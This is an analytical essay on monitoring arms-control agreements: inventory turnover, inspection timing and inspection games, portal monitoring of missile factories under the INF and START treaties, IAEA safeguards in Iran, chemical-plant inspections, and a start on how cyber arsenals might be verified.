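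Leaks can do more damage. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools that security researchers linked to the NSA. In April 2017 it released a set of exploits for Windows. Microsoft had patched most of the flaws a month earlier, so most of the exploits were no longer zero-days, but publication gave working code to anyone who wanted it. In May 2017 criminals used one of them, EternalBlue, to spread the WannaCry ransomware across computers whose owners had not installed the patch. A treaty that counted only zero-days would have dropped the patched exploits from the inventory, even though they still worked against many targets.

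Software makers can also disable a group of exploits without knowing that those exploits exist. Flaws that BUSBY found in 2010 fared worse than those from any other year. Ablon and Bogart suggest that protections software makers introduced from 2011 may have blocked whole types of attack.

The owner of a cyber inventory may not know which vulnerabilities it has lost. The RAND analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each vulnerability but could not settle the status of 24 out of 207, or about 12%. The surest check was to try the exploit on the latest version of the software, but they usually did not have permission. Even that test would not reveal whether another government had secretly found the same flaw. A state that declared its zero-days in good faith might therefore get the number wrong, whereas Russia could establish how many missiles it had by counting them.

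## How often must a monitor look?

Turnover limits how long a declaration stays accurate, and breakout time limits how long a monitor can wait before looking for cheating. Simple formulas give a rough interval for each, and these intervals can differ widely for the same weapon.

### How fast a declaration goes out of date

Suppose a state makes *p* items a year and each lasts *L* years on average. If it holds *S* items, it loses about *S*/*L* of them a year. The stock stops changing when losses equal production, at *S* = *pL*. A state that builds ten missiles a year and keeps each for 30 years will end up with 300.

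If every item runs the same risk of loss at every moment, the share of a declared stock that disappears in *T* years is

1 − e^(−*T*/*L*)

where e is about 2.718. The table applies this to a six-monthly declaration. It also gives the share of newly made items that a state would make and lose between two reports, so that they never appear in any declaration, and the interval after which a tenth of the stock has gone.

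| Mean life of the item | Stock lost in six months | New items that no report includes | Time until 10% is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years (a missile) | 1.7% | 0.8% | 3.2 years |
| 6.9 years (an exploit, on RAND's average) | 7% | 3.5% | 8.7 months |
| One year | 39% | 21% | 38 days |
| One month | over 99% | 83% | 3 days |

The assumption of constant risk is crude. Governments tend to retire missiles in batches, so a young force loses almost none for years, while an old one may lose many at once. Ablon and Bogart found that exploits are at the highest risk soon after discovery. The formula is better for comparing weapons than for predicting one state's losses.

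Notifications could correct the count between declarations, as they did under New START. A state that kept a stock of 69 exploits, each lasting a year on average, would make 69 and lose 69 each year, which would require 138 notices. The New START parties exchanged roughly 1,800 a year, so that number would be manageable, but a rival would need some way to check the notices.

### Two states with the same count

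Two states would make identical declarations of 69 exploits if one made ten a year that each lasted 6.9 years and the other made 69 a year that each lasted one year.

If a leak destroys both stocks, each state rebuilds along the curve *pL*(1 − e^(−*t*/*L*)), where *t* is the time since the loss. Recovering half the stock takes 0.69 × *L* years, which is 4.8 years for the first state and 0.7 for the second. After six months the first has about five exploits and the second has 27. If both states instead agreed to stop production, the second would disarm faster. After a year it would have about 25 exploits left, while the first would still have 60.

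Counts are also slow to show increased production of long-lived items. Doubling output would raise the first state's stock only from 69 to 74 in six months, which could easily be an error or good luck, but it would raise the second state's stock to 96. Repeated counts of short-lived weapons therefore track production fairly well, even though each count is soon out of date.

A monitor can estimate production by dividing the stock by the average life, but only if it knows the average life. RAND put the average life of one group's exploits at 5.4 to 8.8 years. With 69 exploits in stock, that gives about eight to 13 new exploits a year. The estimate also fails if the stock is still growing or shrinking.

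### The timing rule

A monitor has to detect cheating and respond to it before breakout. If the cheater knows the schedule and starts just after an inspector leaves, detection takes the whole interval plus the time analysts need to work out what the next inspection found. This gives a rule for the longest safe interval:

inspection interval + time to analyse + time to respond < breakout time

If breakout takes a year and the response takes four months, as in the earlier example, and analysis takes one month, inspections must be less than seven months apart. Inspections every six months would be barely enough.

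For exploits, this rule requires much more frequent checks than the turnover calculation does. Given RAND's estimate of an exploit's average life, a declaration every eight months would be about 90% accurate. But BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they already knew into a working exploit. To stop a state from adding a single exploit, a monitor would have to look more often than every three weeks, even if analysis and response took no time. One exploit seldom gives a militarily significant advantage, so the relevant breakout time is how long a state needs to build a useful set of them, which is longer and much harder to estimate.

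The rule also assumes that each inspection finds the violation if there is one. If each inspection independently has only a 20% chance of finding it, a monitor needs 11 inspections to have a 90% chance, all within the time the rule allows for one.

### How the IAEA sets its intervals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It times these checks by estimating how much material a state would have to take and how long the state would need to turn it into bomb parts.

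The amount is the significant quantity, roughly what a state would need for one bomb after allowing for losses in manufacture. The conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into finished metal components. The 2001 edition of the agency's safeguards glossary combined these with target detection times, called timeliness goals:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
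|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as compounds | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Conversion time is a cautious estimate of breakout time. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built every facility it needs, tested the processes with substitute materials and assembled the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The estimate also leaves out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. In 2001 the agency could accept longer detection times in states where it had concluded there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity. By the 2022 edition, it was planning inspections for each state separately, taking account of the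 state's nuclear industry and technical skills.

The timeliness goals cover abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity in a short time. A state could instead take a little at a time over a year. To detect this, the agency compares the operator's records of what entered and left a plant with a physical inventory, in addition to making periodic visits.

More frequent checks help less if the measurements are imprecise. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) estimated that at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, the unexplained difference in the accounts was 0.5% to 1% of the material handled. A pilot plant that processed 80 tonnes of fuel a year would handle about 800 kg of plutonium, so the difference could hide 4 to 8 kg. In a plant ten times as large, he thought, a state could divert a significant quantity undetected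 in about a month.

Cochran, who worked on nuclear weapons issues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, also thought the timeliness goals were too lenient. The goal for plutonium metal is one month, but the agency itself estimates the conversion time at seven to ten days. He calculated that in 1945 the Los Alamos laboratory made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even if the detection time matched the conversion time, the agency's staff would have too little time to report to its governing board, and the board too little time to report to the UN Security Council.

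By the timing rule, Cochran is right, because the goals leave no time for a response. They roughly match the upper end of the conversion times, and for plutonium metal they exceed it. The agency's advisers proposed the goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines. Cochran reported that actual inspections were even less frequent than the goals called for, because of limited resources and resistance from member countries.

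But the agency also relies on deterrence. If a government expects inspectors to expose it within weeks, it may decide not to divert material even though it could finish a bomb first. Its decision depends on how much it fears the consequences. Game theorists have studied how inspectors should time their visits against an opponent who reasons this way.

### Fixed or random visits

In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) consider a plant that gets a thorough inspection at the end of each year and some shorter inspections in between. The thorough inspection always exposes a violation. The operator chooses when to start cheating and wants to stay undetected for as long as possible. The inspector chooses the dates of the shorter inspections and wants to detect the cheating as soon as possible.

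If the operator knows that a single extra visit will come in the middle of the year, he has six months whether he starts on 1 January or just after the visit. With *k* evenly spaced visits, he has 1/(*k* + 1) of a year.

Now suppose the inspector keeps the date secret and the operator can't tell when the check takes place, perhaps because a remote sensor makes it. If the operator delays his start by one day, he loses a day of cheating, but the inspection may fall on that day, and then nobody will look again until the end of the year. These two effects cancel out if the inspector sets the chance of an inspection on any given day at one divided by the number of days left in the year. That chance is 1 in 365 at the start of January and about 1 in 184 at the start of July. The daily chances add up to one in about the third week of August, so the inspector never comes later than that. Whichever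 day before then the operator starts, he can expect to cheat undetected for an average of 1/e of a year, or 4.4 months, which is about 1.6 months less than if he knew the date.

H. Diamond solved the game for any number of visits in 1982. For the last row, the table uses his approximation for large numbers.

| Visits between annual inspections | Average time undetected, known and evenly spaced dates | Average time undetected, random and hidden dates |
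|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 2.6 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 1.8 months |
| 11 | 1 month | 0.5 months |

When visits are frequent, random timing cuts the average delay by almost half, so an inspector could achieve the same average with about half as many visits. But the advantage disappears if the operator can see each visit and decide what to do next. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyses this version of the game. With one visit, the operator can start at once or wait until the inspectors have left, and he will choose whichever gives him more time before detection. The inspector does best to come exactly halfway through the year, even if the operator knows the date. On-site inspectors are hard to miss, so this version probably fits most treaty inspections. Satellites and hidden sensors are closer to the version in which the operator can't see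 the visits.

Random timing also removes a guarantee. With a known visit in the middle of the year, the operator never has more than six months before the next inspection, so the inspector always catches a violation that takes seven months. Under the random schedule, an operator who needs just under seven months can start at the end of May with a 54% chance that the visit has already taken place.

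If breakout takes only a little over four months, random timing is better than a fixed date. An operator who expects a visit in the middle of the year can start in January and finish before it. If the inspector secretly chooses between the end of April and the end of August, with equal chances, any attempt has at least a 50% chance of being under way at the April, August or year-end inspection. Inspectors should therefore space their visits evenly if they have enough to keep every gap shorter than breakout time, and otherwise keep the dates unpredictable.

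Avenhaus and Krieger separate these two aims, linking the shortest average delay to the IAEA's phrase "early detection" and discovery before a deadline to "timely detection". They also warn that a schedule which allows a visit at any moment is hard to carry out, since a plant may not admit inspectors at 2:17 on a Sunday morning, and suggest using the nearest practicable time.

The possibility of missing a violation changes the best date for an inspection. If the operator can see the visit and it finds a violation only half the time, the formulas in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) imply that the inspector should come after four months instead of six, because a missed violation will continue until the end of the year. The operator can then expect a violation to go undetected for eight months.

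Avenhaus also shows that if the operator gains *d* for each year of undetected cheating and loses *b* when the inspector exposes him, he will comply when *b* is larger than *d* multiplied by the time he expects to stay undetected. The punishment must outweigh six months of gains if the visit is perfect but visible, and only 4.4 months if it is random and hidden. More frequent inspections can therefore make up for weaker punishment. Even with goals that fail the timing rule, the IAEA may be able to deter a state, but only if that state expects other governments to act on what inspectors find.

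Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. In its accounting tests, the IAEA usually sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. A monitor that ran one such test a month at 5% would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A daily test would produce about 18 false alarms a year. The monitor could make the test less sensitive, but would then miss more real violations.

### Three inspections or seven

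Melvin Dresher published the first inspection game in the open literature in 1962 and suggested that governments might use it to verify a ban on nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union were then arguing over how many on-site inspections such a ban required.

An invented example shows how the number of inspections matters. Suppose that seismographs record 50 events a year that could be earthquakes or tests, that five of them are secret tests, and that an inspection always identifies a test. If inspectors chose events at random, three inspections would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. In practice, inspectors would pick the most suspicious events, which would raise both figures, but they might also miss a test at a site they inspected, which would lower them.

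Neither figure is close to certainty, and whether either is enough depends on how a state would weigh exposure against the benefit of testing. In Avenhaus's model for a single decision to cheat, the state complies if the expected punishment outweighs the expected gain. With three inspections, the punishment would have to be at least 2.6 times the gain from the tests, and with seven, 0.8 times the gain would be enough. Seismologists could estimate the odds of detection, but they could not tell President Kennedy how much Khrushchev feared exposure or how much harm a few secret tests would do. Daley describes the rival figures as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

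The history of the bargaining supports him. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States proposed 20 inspections a year in 1960 and seven in February 1963. The Soviet Union offered three in August 1960. In November 1961 it rejected all inspections, saying that the West wanted them only to send "NATO spies", but by February 1963 it said it might accept two or three. Changes in the science could hardly have altered its fear of espionage that much.

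Some of the American reduction reflected better science. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that in July 1962 Arthur Dean, who led the American delegation, said new detection methods might make international control stations unnecessary. The Kennedy administration quickly said that his remark did not reflect its policy. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, officials within the administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

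In April 1963 the American and British ambassadors offered a compromise of about 30 inspections in total over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to a press report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. A single total might have suited an inspector better than a yearly quota, because the West could have saved visits for a year with many suspicious events and Moscow could not have known when to expect them.

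Khrushchev did not accept. On 15 July 1963, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, he told the American and British negotiators that he would permit no inspections and withdrew his earlier offer of two or three. They answered that their governments would prefer a complete ban but would accept an uninspected ban covering three environments but not underground tests.

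## What happened when agreements monitored production?

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's inspectors watch what left one of its factories. On 2 July 1988, 24 American inspectors reached Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, and a Soviet team arrived at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. The Soviet government let the Americans live beside its missile factory, almost 25 years after Khrushchev told Western negotiators that he would permit no inspections. Inspectors later found it harder to follow the production of nuclear fuel in Iran and of chemicals in thousands of civilian plants.

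### The gate at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty banned both producing and possessing intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, at Votkinsk, and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile, there. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history, the clearest differences were inside the canister. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long, compared with 3.07 metres for the SS-25's. American officials worried that a banned missile might leave the plant in an SS-25 canister.

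Each side could therefore station up to 30 inspectors outside one plant in the other country, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter and check vehicles at the exits, but could not go inside. This arrangement, called portal monitoring, works only if everything inspectors need to check has to pass through the gate. At Magna, the plant's owner built a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around 185 acres. The United States built a single road for all vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage.

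The Federation of American Scientists reports that 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the Magna plant each week. Soviet inspectors did not have to search them all. They used a tape and a fixed measuring rod to check whether a cargo exceeded 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, the size of the first stage of the American Pershing II missile. The two governments later reduced the length threshold to 3.25 metres. Inspectors could rule out a banned missile from a cargo's dimensions alone, without learning much about what else the plant made.

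Inspectors at Votkinsk needed a further step because the permitted missile was larger than the banned one, so any railcar that could hold a permitted missile could also hold a banned one. When a railcar came out, Soviet officials declared whether it contained a missile, and the Americans measured the railcar to check the declaration. A cable then pulled the railcar through CargoScan, an X-ray system that measured the second stage inside the closed canister. Eight times a year, the Americans could also choose a missile and have its canister opened so they could see it.

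Opening canisters would have been a weak check without CargoScan, the X-ray system. If 80 missiles left the plant in a year and one of them was banned, eight random openings would have had only a 10% chance of finding it. CargoScan could examine every missile, and the United States did not consider its monitoring fully operational until the system worked.

That took almost 21 months. Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, the equipment and the operating procedures, and Soviet engineers had to construct the building. The Americans finished installing the X-ray equipment in January 1990. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials raised new concerns in late February about X-ray safety, joint operation and the storage of the magnetic tapes.

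On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviet side refused to let the Americans scan it. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building inside the American compound while their governments discussed the matter. On the evening of 9 March the plant's officials announced they were moving it out. The Americans photographed it and had the canister opened, but two more railcars left the same day after only manual checks. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The Los Angeles Times (1990) called the protest probably the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty, and reported that officials feared conservative critics would use the episode against the next arms agreements.

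Experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedures, and CargoScan was scanning railcars by the end of March. The two unscanned railcars could hardly have changed the military balance. But the episode showed that even with better equipment, resident inspectors who see a violation at once can't stop the train, and their government still has to decide how to respond.

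Some American officials thought they had asked for too much technology. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that one early lesson of the treaty was a tendency towards "overkill", because complicated instruments had caused delays. The same officials expected that a treaty on long-range missiles might need such instruments anyway.

### What the gate cost

The American inspectors spent most of their working time waiting. A nurse who joined the team in 1991 described 12-hour shifts in a small metal building, watching the traffic. The team lived on about two and a half acres and had to ask a day in advance for permission to leave, which they often did not get. Up to 23 of the 30 inspectors worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services.

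Early in the treaty, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the two sites would cost the United States $30 million to $50 million a year. *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* (Krass 1996) reports that Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, later found an average annual cost of $12.4 million in 1989 dollars. This was still about ten times what the United States spent each year on the treaty's short inspections of missile bases. Those inspections cost an average of $60,000 each, so the same money would have paid for about 200 of them.

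Krass, a physicist who had worked on arms control, doubted that monitoring factory gates was worthwhile. Neither government had much military reason to hide intermediate-range missiles by the late 1980s, and satellites would have made hiding them risky. He thought inspections were valuable mainly because agreeing to them showed that the Soviet government wanted to cooperate. By 1996, he wrote, negotiators had lost enthusiasm for portal monitoring as its cost became clearer.

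His argument is strong for the INF Treaty, where monitoring at the gate only had to show that a particular missile was absent. It is weaker for a treaty that allows some missiles, where monitoring has to establish how many there are.

### Counting missiles under START

During the START negotiations, the Soviet Union was deploying long-range missiles on trucks and trains, and American analysts did not know how many it had built. Mobile missiles are designed to be hard to find. Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) explains that counting them at the factory gave some assurance that Russia was not secretly building extra missiles to break out of the treaty.

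From January 1995, American monitors at Votkinsk counted missiles as they left the plant. According to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, they could measure every vehicle and look inside any that was large enough, but START did not let them use X-rays. Imaging probably mattered less when the aim was to count missiles of a permitted type. The monitors also recorded each missile's unique identifier, which gave later inspectors at the bases a list to check against.

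A count at one gate would miss missiles built before the treaty or assembled elsewhere. START addressed these risks with an opening declaration, inspections of suspect sites and a limit on spares. According to the Congressional Research Service, each side could keep at most 250 undeployed mobile missiles and 110 undeployed mobile launchers. The limit reduced the number of missiles a government could add quickly from its declared stores, but it did not prevent breakout.

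Negotiators had trouble making the monitoring reciprocal because the United States had no mobile long-range missiles in service. To persuade Moscow to accept inspectors at its factories, Washington classified its Peacekeeper missile as mobile, which put an American plant under the same rules, although the missile was never deployed that way. The United States later stopped making Peacekeepers, and Russia's right to monitor the plant, at Promontory in Utah, ended in April 2001. Monitoring at both INF gates ended the following month. Monitoring at a third START plant, at Pavlograd in Ukraine, had lasted only from January to May 1995.

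American monitors then watched Votkinsk for another eight years with no Russian counterparts in Utah. The Moscow Times' *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On* presents this as background to Moscow's demand that a new agreement bar foreign monitors from Russian territory. Moscow refused a US request to extend the monitoring. The last 20 inspectors left on 4 December 2009, hours before START expired, according to AFP's *US inspectors quit Russia missile plant as treaty ends* (2009).

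The Washington Times (2009) reported that Republicans in Congress said nothing could replace a daily presence at the plant. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association replied that the importance of the loss depended on what other monitoring the two governments agreed to. The administrations of George W. Bush and Barack Obama blamed each other for giving up the site. The Brookings Institution's *The End of START* judged that Washington seemed to care more about telemetry from missile tests than about monitoring the plant.

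### Forty-eight hours' notice

New START replaced the resident monitors with a requirement to give notice at least 48 hours before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory. The notice gave analysts time to point a satellite at the plant, and the missile's identifier then entered the shared database.

The message did not give Washington an independent count. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics also worried about the identifiers. Russia now supplied them, so critics thought the United States could not be sure that each number belonged to only one missile. Two missiles with the same number could pass as one if inspectors never saw both.

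American negotiators accepted the risk because they had the record built up under START and Russia was producing missiles slowly. At six or seven missiles a year, a resident team would have seen one about every eight weeks. If monitoring had still cost what the auditors found under the INF Treaty, it would have come to nearly $2 million per missile counted, in 1989 dollars. This estimate is somewhat high because the INF figure also covered the American site.

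The reasoning depended on Russia keeping production low and continuing to send notices, but Russia stopped sending treaty notifications in February 2023. Russia could also have expelled resident monitors when it suspended its participation in the treaty, but they would have left a record, checked by Americans, of every missile that left Votkinsk until then.

### Accounting for nuclear material

A missile is a single object that somebody can number. Uranium is a gas or a powder for much of its time in a nuclear plant, and a thief or a government could take it a little at a time. The IAEA therefore treats a plant rather like a bank account, using a method called material balance accounting. Over a period, usually a year, it compares what should be in the plant with what is there:

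unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an enrichment plant starts the year with 50 kg of uranium-235, the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It receives 400 kg in natural uranium and ships 390 kg in its product and waste, so its books show 60 kg. If inspectors find 58 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. The material may have stuck to the inside of the pipes, the measurements may be wrong, or someone may have taken it.

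Inspectors can't tell which from the figure alone. If errors at such a plant usually come to two or three kilograms, a missing two kilograms means little. The errors grow with the amount of material a plant handles, which is why Cochran worried about large plutonium plants. The agency also uses seals, cameras and visits so that it doesn't depend on the accounts alone.

Accounts are also slow. An enrichment plant separates out the lighter uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas in tubes called centrifuges. It could start producing more highly enriched material soon after an inspector left. In January 2016 the IAEA began using a continuous monitor at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. A detector on a pipe counts gamma rays from the uranium-235 inside, and pressure and temperature sensors show how much gas there is in total. Dividing the amount of uranium-235 by the total gives the enrichment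 level at every moment. Without the monitor, inspectors would have had to take samples and wait for laboratory results.

The monitor measures only the gas in its own pipe, so it can't detect a second plant. To do that, the IAEA had to look at earlier stages of production.

### Following Iran's centrifuges

The nuclear deal that Iran and six world powers reached in July 2015 limited Iran to operating 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type for ten years and to a stockpile of 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas for 15 years. The Obama administration estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to a year.

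A secret plant could have made that estimate wrong, but it would have needed both uranium and centrifuges, which the deal tried to make hard to divert. For 25 years the IAEA could check that all of Iran's uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills make from mined ore, went to a declared conversion plant. For 20 years it could monitor rotor tubes, the spinning parts of a centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints between rotor sections.

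Iran gave the agency an opening inventory of these parts, which inspectors could count and number. Iran also declared the specialised machines that shaped the tubes, so that the agency could monitor those machines with cameras. Inspectors could then compare the number of rotors leaving the workshops with the number installed, in storage or broken. If workers made 100 rotors and inspectors could find only 95, they would ask about the other five. The agency estimated that its extra work under the deal would cost about $10 million a year.

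The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped giving the agency the extra access it had under the deal. Iran and the agency temporarily agreed that the cameras would keep recording, Iran would hold the recordings, and the agency would see them if the deal was restored. If this had worked, inspectors could have filled the gap in their record later by watching the recordings.

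In June 2021 an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, Iran, damaged the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras there. Iran removed them and did not agree to replacements until December, and the agency never received the recordings from one destroyed camera. In June 2022, after the agency's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, Iran had 27 more cameras removed, so they no longer recorded footage that the agency could later recover.

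The IAEA concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotors, bellows and uranium ore concentrate, and said it would not be able to restore that knowledge. If monitoring resumed, the agency would have to establish a new baseline from whatever Iran showed it and Iran's own records.

Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants under an older safeguards agreement, so the IAEA could keep estimating how much enriched uranium Iran had. It knew the stock reasonably well but not Iran's capacity to enrich it further. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contained enough uranium-235 for about ten bombs by the agency's measure. By a rough calculation, one set of about 175 advanced centrifuges could enrich enough of it for one bomb to 90%, the usual level for weapons, in less than a month. A government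 could hide that many machines in an ordinary industrial building.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors left. They later returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. The agency had already been unable to count Iran's centrifuges for years. In November 2025 it reported that it had also lost continuity of knowledge of the enriched uranium stock, which it had been unable to verify for five months.

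The attacks ended monitoring of the material, but the record of centrifuges had already broken down for political reasons. Iran used access as leverage, withdrawing it in stages as its disputes with the United States and the agency's board worsened. As a result, the agency had the least information when other governments most wanted it.

### Civilian chemical plants

Votkinsk made missiles, and centrifuges have few users, but the same chemical reactors can make pesticides, medicines or an ingredient of a nerve agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, banned chemical weapons and gave the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) the right to inspect civilian industry.

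Most obligations depend on quantity. The convention lists chemicals in schedules according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them:

| Type of chemical | Example | A plant must declare above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their closest ingredients | Sarin | Nearly all production | Any declared plant |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with limited civilian use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
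| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

In the last group, chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements common in chemical weapons, have lower thresholds, but only for declarations. Each country can hold no more than a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, for purposes such as medicine and testing protective equipment.

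For Schedule 2 chemicals, companies report how much they made, used and traded, and also their production capacity. The convention defines capacity as the amount a plant could make in a year with the process it uses or plans to use, normally the plant's design figure. This figure is easy to declare and check, but it doesn't show how much of another chemical the plant could make if its managers changed the process, which is what a rival would want to know. The rule in the last row of the table covers that risk crudely, by opening plants to inspection because of what their equipment could be used for.

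OPCW inspectors give 48 hours' notice of a Schedule 2 inspection, which can last four days. At most other plants, they give five days' notice and stay for one day. They check whether the plant matches its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals, but companies can withhold trade secrets. The OPCW carries out about 240 of these inspections a year among roughly 5,000 eligible plants. At that rate, visiting each plant once would take about 20 years, though inspectors go to the riskier ones more often.

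Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit plants occasionally instead of monitoring the gates continuously, so a company that diverted chemicals for a few weeks would run little risk of meeting an inspector. The convention allows another country to demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not, but no country has ever done so. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on grounds of national security.

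Cost partly explains such light checks. Krass observed in 1996 that governments had given little weight to the expense to themselves and industry while their main aim was to get rid of the weapons. He saw a warning in the IAEA, whose safeguards budget had been roughly level since 1984 although it had more plants and material to check.

The best-documented violations since 1997 did not involve companies diverting chemicals from declared civilian plants. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The OPCW found gaps in that declaration over the following years, and investigators concluded that Syrian forces used sarin in 2017. Routine factory visits could not have corrected a false initial declaration. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent of a kind that the schedules did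 not list until member states added Novichoks the following year.

It is hard to know how much difference the industry inspections made. They may have deterred governments from using civilian plants, or governments that wanted chemical weapons may have preferred secret military sites anyway. The inspections also require companies to keep records that they otherwise might not, which is useful even if inspectors catch no one.

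### What made production observable

The three cases differ most in how many places inspectors had to watch and how easily they could recognise what came out:

| | Missiles at Votkinsk | Centrifuges in Iran | Chemicals in civilian plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites to watch | One plant | A few workshops | About 5,000 plants |
| Special equipment | Missile assembly lines | Machines that shape rotor tubes | Often none, since the same reactors make many products |
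| Known point that the product passes | A single guarded exit | Workshop cameras and sealed stores | None for most products |
| Starting stock | Declared and inspected under START | Declared, with numbered parts | Declared, but incomplete in Syria's case |

Monitoring only a few sites keeps the cost down. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) that compliance and inspections under START would cost the United States $100 million to $390 million a year. It named continuous monitoring of key plants as one reason START would be the most expensive of the five agreements it studied. Monitoring 5,000 chemical plants at a tenth of the cost the auditors found for the two INF sites would cost more than $3 billion a year.

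Special equipment makes production easier to monitor because a government must obtain it to build a second, secret production line. Someone may notice the purchase, and inspectors know which machines to watch. But the equipment can become less specialized over time. Iran's later centrifuges had carbon-fibre rotors, and aircraft and sports companies also use carbon fibre.

Inspectors can count a physical product without entering the factory if it has to pass a known point. Monitoring the gate at Magna worked because a Pershing II motor was too large to leave in a car. It would have failed for a product small enough to carry in a pocket unless inspectors searched everyone who left, and no government has agreed to such searches at a missile factory.

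Inspectors don't always need to watch continuously. Krass reports that under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, states could observe the destruction of tanks from beginning to end, but found it enough to record serial numbers at the start and check them against the wreckage afterwards. This worked because the recorded numbers let inspectors confirm whether each tank had been destroyed. The method wouldn't work for newly made items, which have no number until someone records one.

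The declared starting stock matters most when something goes wrong later. A monitor who watches production knows only what has been added since the watching began:

present stock = starting stock + items made − items lost or used

If any term on the right is missing, the left side is unknown. Suppose a country declares 1,000 rotors and its workshops can make at most 300 a month. If the cameras are off for ten months, it could have made up to 3,000 more, so its stock could be anywhere from 1,000 to 4,000, ignoring breakages. When the cameras return, they will record every new rotor, but the stock will still be uncertain by 3,000.

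The uncertainty depends on production capacity as well as the length of the gap. If the workshops could make only ten rotors a month, the same ten months would leave an uncertainty of 100 rotors, which the monitor might accept. A government can therefore tolerate a longer gap if it knows its rival's production capacity is small.

The uncertainty left by a gap in monitoring fades if the items made during it do not last. If rotors lasted one year on average, with a constant risk of loss, half of those made during the gap would be gone after about eight months, and about 95% after three years. Missiles and stored centrifuge parts last for decades, so uncertainty about how many were made during a gap lasts much longer.

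Inspectors can sometimes make up for a gap in their records by counting the stock again. If they lost their records for a plant but found all its enriched uranium still in sealed cylinders, they could weigh it and start afresh. They can't do this for centrifuge rotors, because a country could store them in any warehouse and inspectors would not know where to look. For such items, the production record is the only good evidence of the total, and nobody can reconstruct it afterwards without trusting the country that stopped the cameras.

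## Could a cyber arsenal, or its production, be monitored?

Exploits are even easier to hide than centrifuge rotors, since a copy fits on a memory stick. No treaty limits cyber arsenals, but researchers have considered what inspectors would have to check under one, and a few have built parts of the tools needed to do so.

### A New START database for exploits

A cyber version of New START's database would need similar information about every vulnerability, exploit, implant and access:

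| New START entry | Cyber equivalent | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Type of missile | Kind of item, and the software or network it works against | Shows a rival what to repair |
| Identifier | A digital fingerprint of the code | Changes if a programmer alters one line |
| Base | The agency and network that hold the item | Copies can be in many places at once |
| Deployed or non-deployed | In development, ready, installed in a target, or spent | Reveals operations in progress |

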